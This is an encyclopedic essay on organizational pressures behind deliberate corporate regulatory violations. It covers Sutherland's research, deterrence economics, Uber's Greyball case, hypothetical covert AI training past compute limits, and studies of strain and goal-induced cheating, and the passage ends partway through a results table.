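# Organizational pressures that push firms into deliberate regulatory violations

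## What a deliberate regulatory violation is

A deliberate regulatory violation is a breach of a rule by people acting for a firm who know, or deliberately avoid learning, that the rule forbids what they do. Examples include manufacturers secretly agreeing on prices and a company selling goods under labels its managers know to be false. Criminologists, economists and students of organizations have spent more than eighty years asking why established companies, which have lawyers and reputations to lose, commit such violations. The question now extends to the conditions under which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) would secretly train a model past a legal limit.

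Study of the subject began on 27 December 1939, when Edwin Sutherland, then president of the American Sociological Society, spoke to a joint meeting of sociologists and economists in Philadelphia. The printed address, *White-Collar Criminality* (1940), criticizes criminologists for concluding that poverty causes crime from studies of people in prison, fewer than two percent of whom came from the upper class. Sutherland later collected the decisions of courts and regulatory commissions against seventy of the largest American corporations and published the results in *White Collar Crime* (1949). *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (Simpson, 2019) reports that he found 980 adverse decisions, an average of 14 per company, and that criminal courts made only 158 of them.

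The 1939 address grouped crimes against an employer with crimes on an employer's behalf, and later writers separated the two. In one of its examples, an officer of a grocery chain embezzled $600,000 in a year. In another, a group of car companies advertised loans at 6 percent, when the true rate was 11, to help sell cars. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, reserve the term "corporate crime" for illegal acts that companies or their officials undertake mainly to benefit the company, whether the law is criminal, civil or regulatory. A firm has much less reason to catch a manager whose offence brings in money than one who embezzles from it. Everything that follows concerns offences meant to benefit the firm.

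Sutherland insisted that corporate crimes were deliberate, not slips over technical regulations. The tallies of decisions against firms cannot establish that by themselves. *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (1945) reports Sutherland's earlier count of 547 decisions, 49 of them made by criminal courts. Sutherland argued that 473 of the 547 were nonetheless findings of crime because the statutes made the conduct punishable, but conceded that some of the agencies did not have to prove intent. Paul Tappan replied in 1947 that conduct cannot be called a crime until the criminal law's own tests, including deliberate intent, have been met. Tappan's point about intent matters however "crime" is defined, because a ruling that a firm broke a rule does not by itself establish that anyone there meant to break it.

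Sutherland inferred intent from the act itself. Each year the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, examined several hundred thousand advertisements, judged about 50,000 of them probably false, and picked out some 1,500 as patently false. A seller who describes gum-wood furniture as mahogany seldom does so by accident. The inference is less reliable when a factory exceeds an emissions limit, because the same meter reading could result from a decision or a worn valve. Researchers still rarely have a criminal court's finding to rely on. Of the 10,812 federal cases against large companies that Simpson and co-workers assembled for the years from 1996, fewer than 5 percent were criminal.

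### The elements

A regulatory violation is deliberate when someone with authority over the conduct knows that it breaks a rule that applies to the firm, or avoids finding out, and the firm goes ahead anyway. The people who go ahead with it must also intend the firm to benefit.

Most of the difficulty lies in the knowledge. A company has no mind, only employees who each know part of what it does. As Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, points out, a division of labour can leave every employee doing something legitimate while the pieces add up to a violation that some of them know nothing about. If nobody in authority sees the whole, the violation is not deliberate, however much harm it does. (Knowledge can also wear away over time, as people stop seeing a repeated departure as a departure at all, which sociologists call the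 normalization of deviance.)

A violation can still be deliberate if the people in authority arranged not to see it. *White Collar Crime* describes a food manufacturer that was under orders to stop misrepresenting its products and hired a chemist to check its advertising copy. When the chemist called some proposed claims "dishonest" or "fraudulent", the department manager told the chemist to write instead that a claim did not agree with the scientific findings, or that making it would not be good policy. The manager had plainly understood the warning but wanted no record of it. Such files are one reason proof against individuals so often fails. In the case over the 6 percent car loans, the court convicted the corporations and acquitted every director and executive.

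If a firm breaks a rule by accident, then discovers the breach and does not correct it, the violation is deliberate from the day of discovery.

A violation intended to benefit the firm qualifies even if it loses money. American law on corporate liability applies the same rule. According to Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, a prosecutor must show that the employee meant to further an interest of the corporation, but need not show that the corporation benefited. The intended gain may be revenue, an avoided cost, or time.

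A deliberate violation is covert when the firm conceals it from the regulator. Sutherland thought concealment was normal. He reasoned that a professional thief leaves an obvious theft behind and hides his identity, but a corporation's identity is usually known, so its managers have to hide the offence itself. They also want to keep thinking of themselves as respectable, so they combine public obedience with what *White Collar Crime* calls "secret defections". During the Second World War, when the American government capped the prices of existing brands, many corporations sold the same goods under new brand names for more than the cap allowed, using subsidiaries that nobody associated with the parent.

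### Three pictures of the firm that breaks a rule

Not every breach fits that description, and a regulator who assumes otherwise will badly misjudge some firms. Robert Kagan and John Scholz made this argument in a 1984 chapter. They interviewed inspectors and company managers in the United States and found three working theories of why firms violate the law.

On one theory the firm is an amoral calculator. Vaughan gives the model in its usual form: under competitive pressure, managers break the law to reach the organization's goals unless the penalties they anticipate outweigh the benefit. In symbols, if G is the gain from the breach, p the probability of punishment and F the size of the penalty, the firm violates whenever

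G > p × F.

The expected penalty for a violation is the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment. Suppose a violation saves a firm $10 million and carries a one in ten chance of a $50 million fine. The expected penalty is $5 million, so a firm that compares only the savings and the expected penalty goes ahead. If firms decide this way, regulators can deter violations by raising the fine or by inspecting more often, which raises the chance of punishment.

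A second theory treats the firm as a political citizen. Its managers generally accept that they should obey the law, but they refuse when they think a particular rule, or an inspector's application of it, is unreasonable. Heavier fines may only harden their resistance. Kagan and Scholz recommend that regulators negotiate with these firms by hearing the objection, explaining the rule, and sometimes giving way where the firm has a point.

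The remaining theory is that firms break rules through incompetence, which probably explains many violations. For example, nobody read the regulation, the person who understood it left, or head office never checked what the plant was doing. Fines do little for managers who do not know what to change, so the regulator has to teach them how to comply.

Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement built on any one of these theories backfires when the cause is one of the others. Their sample was small and unsystematic, as they admitted, but some of their evidence is hard to explain by calculation alone. Officials told them that inspectors visited each of three large refineries in a single California county almost every day. The refineries' chances of being caught must have been about the same, yet their violation rates differed sharply. *Rational or Confused Polluters?*, Stafford's statistical study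 of hazardous waste, likewise finds that both calculation and confusion about complicated rules are necessary to explain which facilities comply.

There is little evidence of how often people in organizations weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a rule, since researchers are almost never present when they decide. The best-known early support for the amoral calculator model came from Gilbert Geis's study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, whose executives said they had known it was illegal. Their statements show that they knew, but not that they weighed the costs and benefits. Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public-sector bodies and, as Vaughan reports, found careful assessment of costs and benefits in only two, though that fraction may not carry over to companies. A manager can know that something is forbidden and do it without ever estimating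 the odds of being caught. The definition of deliberate violation therefore does not depend on the amoral calculator model, which is one explanation of why such violations happen.

### Mistakes, disputed readings and open defiance

Kagan and Scholz describe the violator, but an outsider looking at a single breach has the more modest task of identifying what kind of breach it is.

A firm that breaks a rule by mistake does not know it is doing so, and it has no reason to continue once someone points out the violation. If it does continue, the violation is deliberate.

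In a disputed reading, people at the firm know what they are doing and believe, or at least argue, that the rule permits it. The dispute over air permits for the gas turbines at a data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was partly about a question of this kind. Such cases are hard to classify because a lawyer can nearly always produce some argument for the firm's reading, and if nobody at the firm believes that argument, the breach is still deliberate. One useful sign is whether the firm put its reading to the regulator before acting on it or kept quiet and hoped the issue would never come up.

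Open defiance is a deliberate violation without concealment. The firm announces that it will not obey, perhaps because it wants a court to strike the rule down or a legislature to change it. This can harm the public, but the regulator knows about the violation and can go to court immediately.

### Uber's Greyball

Uber's arrival in Portland, Oregon, shows both defiance and concealment. In December 2014, the ride-hailing company openly began offering rides there without permits, and the city promptly sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued. To enforce its rules on the street, the city needed officers to catch drivers carrying passengers, which they did by ordering rides on Uber's app like any other customer.

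Uber had a tool for this called Greyball, which tagged the accounts of people the company suspected of being officials. According to Fortune (2017), the signs included a location near an enforcement agency and a credit card that seemed to belong to a government worker. A tagged user might find no cars available, or see what City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017) describes as ghost cars in a fake version of the app. On 5 December 2014, a city regulatory specialist stood at a Portland concert hall for half an hour and booked four rides, but all four drivers cancelled.

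The city did not learn why until March 2017, when the *New York Times* exposed the tool, called Greyball. Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) followed in April, and by then Uber had admitted the main facts. Between 5 and 19 December 2014, it had used Greyball on 17 accounts, 16 of which the bureau traced to government officials, and had turned away 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. The case has all the elements of a deliberate violation. Portland required a permit, and after the city's letter, nobody running the Portland launch could have doubted its position. According to the *Times*, whose account the bureau repeats, Uber's general counsel had approved the tool. Uber kept taking passengers and stood to gain a foothold in a new market. It described the wider programme to which Greyball belonged as a way to exclude people who used or targeted the service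 improperly, but that description fits city inspectors poorly.

Uber agreed to stop operating in Portland on 21 December 2014 and received a permit under a pilot scheme four months later. The pilot's rules explicitly forbade companies to block city officials from their apps. The bureau then looked for continued evasion by comparing rides that officers ordered through the app with walk-up checks at the airport waiting lot. A company could send its best drivers to a known inspector who ordered a ride, but it could not choose which drivers were checked at the airport. The results did not differ markedly. The bureau found no evidence of Greyball after April 2015, but added that "it is inherently difficult to prove a negative". The city closed its investigation in September 2017, and Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) reported that the city had decided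 not to penalize Uber. Federal prosecutors in California had opened a separate inquiry by the time of the audit.

Portland's bureau sent a questionnaire to 60 American agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had used such software on them, and four said they had evidence.

### Training runs, training compute and covert training

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, and the model predicts what comes next at each point. The software then measures the errors and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made them smaller. A training run repeats this cycle an enormous number of times with new batches, usually on thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks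 or months. Later stages use other material, such as problems with checkable answers, but they also work by adjusting the parameters.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the sort a chip performs. For a model of standard design there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

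where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Roughly two of the six operations go into the prediction and four into working out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips will finish in a little over 17 days.

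Lawmakers like this number because a developer can calculate it before the run begins, and some laws already use it to decide which developers owe extra duties. A legal limit would go further and forbid runs above a given figure. Covert training means exceeding such a limit and hiding it from the regulator. Someone with authority over the run would have to know that the total will pass the limit, or deliberately avoid calculating it, and let the run continue because the firm wants the better model. The firm could hide the violation by reporting a false total, presenting one long run as several short ones, or using a cluster of chips that the regulator has never heard of. An inspector couldn't simply read the total off the finished model and would depend heavily on the developer's own logs, much as Portland's officers depended on Uber's app.

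The neighbouring cases also arise here. An engineer who misplaces a factor of ten has made a mistake. A developer that leaves out the computation it used to generate practice data for the model, arguing that the law counts only training itself, is relying on an interpretation that a regulator may dispute. A company that publishes the true figure and dares the government to sue is openly defying the law. This is a serious problem for the government, but the government still knows what the company has built.

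## Deterrence: when breaking a rule pays, and whether penalties stop firms

The amoral calculator model comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that economists could explain crime as they explain any other choice. His essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), applies this argument to every kind of violation, from murder to tax evasion and white-collar crime. On this view, people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, though their basic motives may be ordinary.

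### Becker's condition

Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Utility is an economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Y is the offender's income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction and U the utility function, then

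EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

A higher p makes the bad outcome more likely and a higher f makes it worse, so either change lowers the expected utility of the offence, as long as the offender prefers more money to less.

The amoral calculator's condition, G > p × F, follows if the firm is risk-neutral, which means that it cares about the average outcome and is indifferent to the spread. Say a firm would be worth W if it obeyed the rule. If it breaks the rule, gains G and escapes punishment, it is worth W + G. If it has to pay a penalty F, it is worth W + G − F. On average, then, a violation leaves the firm with

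p × (W + G − F) + (1 − p) × (W + G) = W + G − p × F,

which is more than W whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. To deter the firm, a government has to set the penalty above G / p.

Suppose a violation would bring in $2 billion and the chance of punishment is 10 percent. The fine then has to exceed $20 billion, ten times the gain. If the chance of punishment is only 5 percent, the fine has to exceed $40 billion. (A court that also confiscates the gain can make do with a fine of just over $18 billion in the first case, but the firm still has to hand over more than $20 billion in all.)

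A risk-neutral firm is indifferent between a 10 percent chance of paying $20 billion and a 1 percent chance of paying $200 billion. The second is much cheaper for the government because it requires fewer inspectors and prosecutors. The larger fine costs society almost nothing in Becker's accounting, since the treasury gains what the offender loses. The best policy against risk-neutral offenders would therefore be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those caught. Becker saw a tendency toward this approach in English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which punished convicts severely but caught few offenders. The policy stops working against firms once the fine exceeds what the firm can pay.

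### Fines larger than the firm

If the firm in the example is worth $15 billion, it can lose at most $15 billion, even if the legal penalty is $20 billion or more. Its expected penalty is 10 percent of $15 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain, so the violation pays. Adding the gain to what a court could seize raises the possible loss to $17 billion and the expected loss to $1.7 billion, which is still less than the gain.

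A firm in this position is judgment-proof: its assets are too small to pay the penalty it would owe, so a larger penalty no longer deters it. Leaving the gain itself out of the assets, the expected penalty is p multiplied by F or W, whichever is smaller, and no fine can deter the firm when p is below G / W. For the $15 billion firm, that threshold is about 13 percent. A very large company can therefore be judgment-proof if the prize is big enough or the chance of punishment small enough. (Later sections work out whether the fines in AI laws run into this limit.)

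Economists first analyzed the problem formally in work on accidents. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) noted that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. By the same logic, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

In Shavell's model, the form of the liability rule also affects how much money an owner must have before the threat of liability leads it to take precautions. Suppose an accident at a plant could cause $100 million of damage, and the owner can cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 2 percent by spending $5 million. The precautions are worthwhile, because they reduce the expected damage from $10 million to $2 million. Now suppose the owner has only $60 million to pay damages. Under strict liability, where the owner pays for any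 accident, it expects to lose $6 million without precautions and $6.2 million with them, including their cost, so it does not take them. Under a negligence rule, an owner who has taken the precautions owes no damages, so it spends the $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $6 million. An owner with only $40 million would not take the precautions under either rule.

A regulatory fine resembles the negligence rule because a firm that complies pays no fine. It can therefore deter some firms that could never pay for the harm they might do. It does not deter the $15 billion firm, because the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of losing everything is still smaller than the gain the firm would give up by complying.

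Criminal fines have the same limit, which the law professor John Coffee described a few years before Shavell in *No Soul to Damn* (1981) and called the "deterrence trap". In his example, no fine can deter a corporation with $10 million from a crime worth $1 million if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent. Coffee thought such a firm was unlikely to be able to borrow the money for a larger fine, since banks would hardly lend a large sum to a newly convicted company that might soon face civil suits. He thought the trap was realistic because a $50,000 bribe might secure a $50 million contract, and hiding a safety defect might spare a manufacturer a recall costing millions.

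Some remedies put more of the offender's money at risk. Shavell (2005) analysed rules that require people to hold minimum assets or liability insurance before engaging in a dangerous activity. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how the customer behaves and set the premium accordingly. If it cannot, the customer has less reason to be careful than without insurance, and a firm that hides a violation from its regulator will presumably hide it from its insurer too. Firms can also deliberately reduce what they stand to lose by placing a risky operation in a subsidiary that owns very little.

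### Punishing the people who decide

The threat of prison is not limited by an offender's wealth, because a person with no money can still lose years of freedom. But unlike fines, prison requires society to pay for guards and buildings and to forgo the prisoner's work. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, treat the choice between fines and imprisonment as one of the basic questions of enforcement. For corporate offences, the case for prison is strongest when the offender cannot pay a fine large enough to deter the offence. Courts can imprison a company's managers, though not the company itself, and Coffee adds that managers also lose their social standing when convicted.

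A second argument for punishing individuals applies even when the firm can afford the fine. The money comes from the shareholders, and perhaps indirectly from employees and customers, most of whom had no part in the offence. Judges know this and hesitate to impose severe fines. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis objects, in the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on the Character Theory of Corporate Punishment*, that corporate fines fail to target the incentives of the people in a position to prevent or instigate a crime. Shareholders mostly don't respond to fines by watching management more closely, and Coffee (2022) explains why in *Crime and the Corporation*. Institutions such as index funds and pension funds hold over 70 percent of the stock of large American companies. They own shares in so many firms that a fine on any one of them hardly matters, and they compete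 on low fees, so they spend little on monitoring.

Becker's condition therefore applies separately to the manager, who has their own gain, chance of punishment and penalty. An executive who expects a $2 million bonus from a violation and a 1 percent chance of prison would be deterred only by a sentence they would pay $200 million to avoid. A low probability of punishment undermines personal penalties as well as corporate fines, and the probability is often low. According to Coffee, senior executives are hard to identify and prosecute because large firms spread decisions over many people. The acquittals in the case over the 6 percent car loans were an early example.

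Coffee argues for punishing both the firm and its managers. Prosecutors can use the same evidence against both, often in one trial, and can offer either of them leniency for testifying against the other. A firm that fears punishment also has a reason to watch its employees, report what it finds and hand over those responsible. By 2022, however, Coffee thought the United States had largely given up this advantage. Prosecutors settled cases on generous terms, and firms received lighter sentences for compliance programmes that had plainly failed. Companies rarely reported their own offences, and even record fines seldom moved their share prices.

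### How often wrongdoing comes to light

All these sums depend on p, which is hard to measure because undiscovered violations leave no record. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate it for financial fraud. The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited roughly one-fifth of all large listed American companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for the next Enron among these companies.

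The method compares these companies with firms that had used other auditors. It rests on two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other firms, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If both hold, then

share of frauds normally caught = rate of exposure at other firms ÷ rate of exposure at Andersen's former clients.

For example, if fraud came to light at 1 percent of ordinary firms and 3 percent of Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

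Dyck and his co-authors compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The estimated share caught was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounting corrections that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general, and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. Their best estimate, 0.33, combines the two measures that the new auditors influenced most. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.24 to 0.45.

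The assumption about equal rates of fraud holds up fairly well. On eight measures of fraud or its likelihood, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies in the years before the scandal. The researchers also found no significant difference in 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded. The other assumption, that the scrutiny exposed every fraud, is surely too strong, since no amount of scrutiny finds everything. If it missed some, the true detection rate is lower than the estimate, so one in three is best read as an upper limit.

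The researchers estimate from this rate that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Earlier research put the figure between 10 and 18 percent, according to University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. The frauds counted are allegations, and nearly all ended in settlements, so no court established intent.

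Detection also does not guarantee punishment. If half of the detected offenders received a serious penalty, p would be one in six, and the fine needed to deter a $2 billion violation would be $12 billion, which the $15 billion firm could pay. If every detected offender paid, $6 billion would be enough. A large firm therefore need not be judgment-proof for offences that come to light as often as securities fraud, provided courts are willing to impose fines several times the gain.

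Many regulatory violations are probably harder to detect than securities fraud, which auditors, investors and their lawyers have reasons to look for. Some of the securities frauds in the researchers' earlier data consisted of hiding another offence from shareholders. The auction house Sotheby's, for instance, had not disclosed that its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. New auditors do not search for price-fixing, so the 0.47 estimate for securities fraud in general is probably too high.

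Coffee argued in 1981 that price-fixing is among the easier corporate crimes to discover. It involves several companies, so many people know about it. High prices also attract new competitors, whom the conspirators must bring in or drive out. Knowledge of a safety or environmental violation can stay inside one firm, and the victims may never learn who harmed them or that anyone did.

People inside the firm matter all the more in such cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators were more important in exposing these frauds than one would expect, while investors, auditors and the stock-market regulator were less so. Access to information and the prospect of a reward made people significantly more likely to come forward.

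Exposure can cost a firm far more than the fine. To estimate the total cost of fraud, Dyck and colleagues used a figure from earlier research, a loss of 25 percent of a company's stock-market value when a fraud comes out. Part of that loss is value that the false accounts had added, but the rest is a penalty that no court imposed, and it belongs in F. Its size must depend on the offence. Customers and investors may leave a firm that lied to them, but they have less reason to leave one whose violation harms only strangers.

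### Studies of enforcement

Becker's condition predicts that firms break fewer rules when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. Researchers have tested this prediction many times, with varied results. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) made the first systematic attempt to combine these results. They wrote the review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of evidence on social policy. They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, but many lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect. According to the abstract, the review summarized 106 studies.

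The review sorts government actions into several categories. "Law" means passing a statute. "Punitive sanctions" are fines, prosecutions and prison sentences, and "regulatory policy" covers routine measures that make discovery more likely, such as inspections or a larger agency budget. Non-punitive actions, such as warning letters, are a separate category, but too few studies examined them for the review to report a result. The review classifies studies that combined several of these measures as "multiple treatments".

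Within each category, the reviewers separated studies of individuals from studies of companies, and comparisons at one point in time from those that followed offenders over a period. They then averaged the effect sizes, which put results from different studies on a common scale. Some effect sizes are differences between two groups, measured in standard deviations, and others are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. For both, a positive number means less offending where there was more enforcement, and a negative number means more offending. If the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the result. The table gives the main averages from Simpson and colleagues.

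| Type of measure | Unit studied | Kind of effect size | Number of effect sizes | Mean effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Companies | Difference | 5 | 0.021 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | Correlation | 11 | 0.029 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies, over time | Correlation | 2 | −0.053 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
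| Regulatory policy | Individuals | Correlation | 2 | 0.095 (0.00 to 0.19) |
| Regulatory policy | Companies | Difference | 8 | 0.871 (0.44 to 1.30) |
| Regulatory policy | Companies | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 (−0.18 to 0.06) |
| Multiple treatments | Individuals | Correlation | 5 | 0.096 (0.00 to 0.19) |
| Multiple treatments | Companies | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 (0.01 to 0.22) |

Of the 25 averages in the review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four was for punitive sanctions. Multiple treatments had a small but statistically significant effect on both individuals and companies. A correlation of 0.114 means that differences in enforcement account for little more than 1 percent of the differences in offending. For regulatory policy, studies that compared groups of companies found a large benefit, but the more numerous correlational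 studies found, if anything, slightly more offending where regulation was stricter.

An average effect near zero does not prove that punishment fails to deter. Agencies punish firms that offend and send inspectors where they expect trouble, so the most heavily policed firms may have bad records even if the policing improves their behaviour. More inspections also uncover more violations, so a researcher who counts offences from official records can mistake better detection for worse behaviour. Simpson and her co-authors acknowledge that most of the studies could not separate cause from effect. The interval for punitive sanctions on companies reaches 0.18, so the true effect could be as large as the one for multiple treatments.

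Small penalties would produce the same result. If a firm expects to gain $2 billion from a violation, doubling a $50 million fine gives it no reason to change course, as Becker's condition predicts. Studies of the fines that governments impose therefore provide little evidence about the effect of fines that would exceed G / p.

The reviewers suggest that combined measures did better because different offenders respond to different things. This fits Kagan and Scholz's account of firms that break rules through calculation, principle or incompetence, since an agency that inspects, advises and punishes can respond to all three. But the category also includes studies whose authors merged several survey questions into one score, for instance the perceived likelihood of prosecution and of inspection. Such a score may predict offending better because it is a more reliable measurement, even if no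 agency used the measures together. All the averages for this category also come from comparisons at a single point in time.

Better-designed studies tended to find weaker deterrence. In the categories where the reviewers could check, experiments found less deterrence than other designs. Studies of punishment that controlled for other influences found less than those that did not, and newer studies generally found less than older ones. Most of the averages were based on fewer than ten studies.

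Two years later, most of the same team published a second meta-analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). It used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies in four categories: law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and multiple treatments. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Multiple treatments again had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Because the two papers share most of their authors and much of their subject, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some education or cooperation, as part of a mixture of measures.

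The criminologist John Braithwaite found these conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, picks out inspections as especially important and argues for looking beyond counts of corporate crime to the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Studies outside the meta-analysis provide some evidence of this kind, linking workplace inspections to lower injury rates. This evidence is useful because injuries are usually easier to count than undiscovered breaches of safety rules.

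A later chapter with the same title as the Campbell review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), draws heavily on the meta-analysis but also covers other research. It concludes that new laws alone are ineffective and that arrest and imprisonment work inconsistently. It finds some support for fines, but they seem to work only in the short term and only when very high.

### Perceived and actual risk

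Most of these studies measure what governments did, but a manager deciding whether to break a rule has to guess what will happen, and that guess may be badly wrong. A manager whose company has never been inspected may think detection is impossible, while one who has just seen a competitor pay a huge fine may overestimate the risk. If so, changes in the real probability of punishment could have no effect on behaviour, and Becker's condition, though correct, would rely on figures that managers don't use.

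Deterrence theorists reply that the theory was always about beliefs. Becker wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". On this reading, p is the manager's own estimate, and a study that compares official penalties with official offence counts tests the theory only indirectly. The Campbell review gives this reply some support, because in nearly all the categories where the reviewers could compare sources, studies based on people's own reports showed stronger deterrence than studies based on official data.

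Another possible explanation for that pattern is that people who have broken a rule for years without trouble come to rate the risk as low. This may happen whenever the same people report both how risky an offence seems and whether they have committed it. Experiments that vary the risk in invented scenarios, described in a later section, avoid this problem but measure only what managers say they would do.

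The reply also makes the theory harder to use. A regulator can change the actual probability of punishment, but can't directly change a manager's estimate of it. Firms have to notice the change first. They will notice frequent inspections, and probably a prosecution in their own industry. But when no firm has ever been punished for a new kind of violation, managers have almost nothing to base an estimate on and may believe whatever suits their plan.

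### Becker's premises in the light of the evidence

Becker's argument depends on offenders responding to expected penalties. The evidence tends to support this assumption but does not settle it, since most of the measured effects are positive, small and uncertain. These results could mean that some firms respond to penalties and others do not, or that nearly all firms would respond if penalties were much larger than they are now. The studies cannot show which explanation is right.

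The idea that a government can replace inspectors with bigger fines is less well supported. The evidence for inspections is somewhat better than the evidence for punishment, and Becker himself cited the common view that offenders fear a more certain punishment more than a heavier one. In his model, that would mean that offenders enjoy risk. A simpler explanation is that a firm can't pay more than it has. Once the fine exceeds the firm's assets, raising it further doesn't increase the expected penalty, but raising the chance of being caught still does.

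His formula also assumes that the person who chooses the offence bears the punishment. In a large company, managers decide and shareholders pay, so a fine can exceed G / p and still fail to deter the managers. This supports punishing managers in principle, but the Campbell review offers little evidence that it works. In the correlational studies it covers, heavier sanctions were associated with more financial offending by individuals but less by companies. From this small number of studies, the review tentatively concludes that punishing the company may work better for financial crime than punishing individuals.

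The condition G > p × F is algebra, so no study could refute it for a firm that maximizes its expected wealth. Such a firm has no financial reason to obey when the gain is large, discovery is unlikely, and it has too few assets to pay a fine that would make the violation unprofitable.

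## Performance targets that cannot be met lawfully

In Becker's model, any gain can tempt a firm to break the rules, whatever the firm wants it for. But in some of the best-documented violations, people faked a result they had promised after finding that they could not deliver it within the rules. Sociologists call the pressure on people in that position "strain".

### Merton's theory and its move to firms

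The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the theory in "Social Structure and Anomie" (1938). He argued that American culture urged everyone to get rich, while American society gave many people few lawful ways to do so. He listed five possible responses. Conformists keep both the goal and the lawful means. Innovators, such as swindlers and burglars, keep the goal but drop the lawful means. Ritualists give up on the goal but keep following the rules, like a clerk who no longer hopes for promotion and never breaks a regulation. Retreatists abandon both, and rebels want to replace both with a different goal and different means.

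Merton used his strain theory mainly to explain crime among the poor, an approach Sutherland attacked a year later. Large companies have plenty of lawful ways to make money, but later sociologists argued that whether those means are enough depends on the goal. Nikos Passas argued in 1990 that because profit has no natural ceiling, a rich company can fall as far short of its aims as a poor one. Diane Vaughan had already applied Merton's ideas to a company in a 1983 book about an Ohio pharmacy chain. After the state's health programme for the poor rejected a large backlog of the chain's claims, the chain's managers forged new ones to recover money they believed the state owed them.

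Identifiable managers set a firm's targets and could change them, whereas no one person can lower a goal that comes from a whole culture. Applying strain theory to firms therefore also requires explaining why the managers didn't change the targets.

The violation usually starts when senior managers set a target and make it clear that they won't accept a miss. The people responsible for meeting it find that they can't do so lawfully, perhaps because the technology isn't good enough, there is too little time, or a regulator has tightened the rules. They could ask for a lower target or more time, or report that they have failed. But if they expect to be refused, or punished for asking, they can only miss the target or break the rule. Someone knows a way to break it that outsiders probably won't notice, and they use it. They also have to hide the violation, because the target wouldn't count as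 met if they admitted cheating.

An amoral calculator breaks rules when it expects to gain from doing so, with or without a target. If the strain of missing a target also leads to cheating, people who miss one should cheat more than people who never had one, even when cheating earns them nothing.

### A laboratory test

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested this prediction on 154 undergraduates. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told 57 of them to do their best. They gave another 44 a goal of nine words a round with no reward for reaching it, and the remaining 53 the same goal with $2 for each round they met it. Nine words was a hard goal, which roughly a tenth of performances in a pilot study had reached.

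The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made nine valid words. Lying looked safe because the experimenters had left the room, nobody had written a name on anything, and the workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes. Students in the paid group took their own earnings from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. But a final round had used different letters for each student, so the researchers could match every answer sheet to its workbook without learning whose it was.

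The table gives the false claims that Schweitzer and colleagues found.

| Group | Students | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal without reward | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
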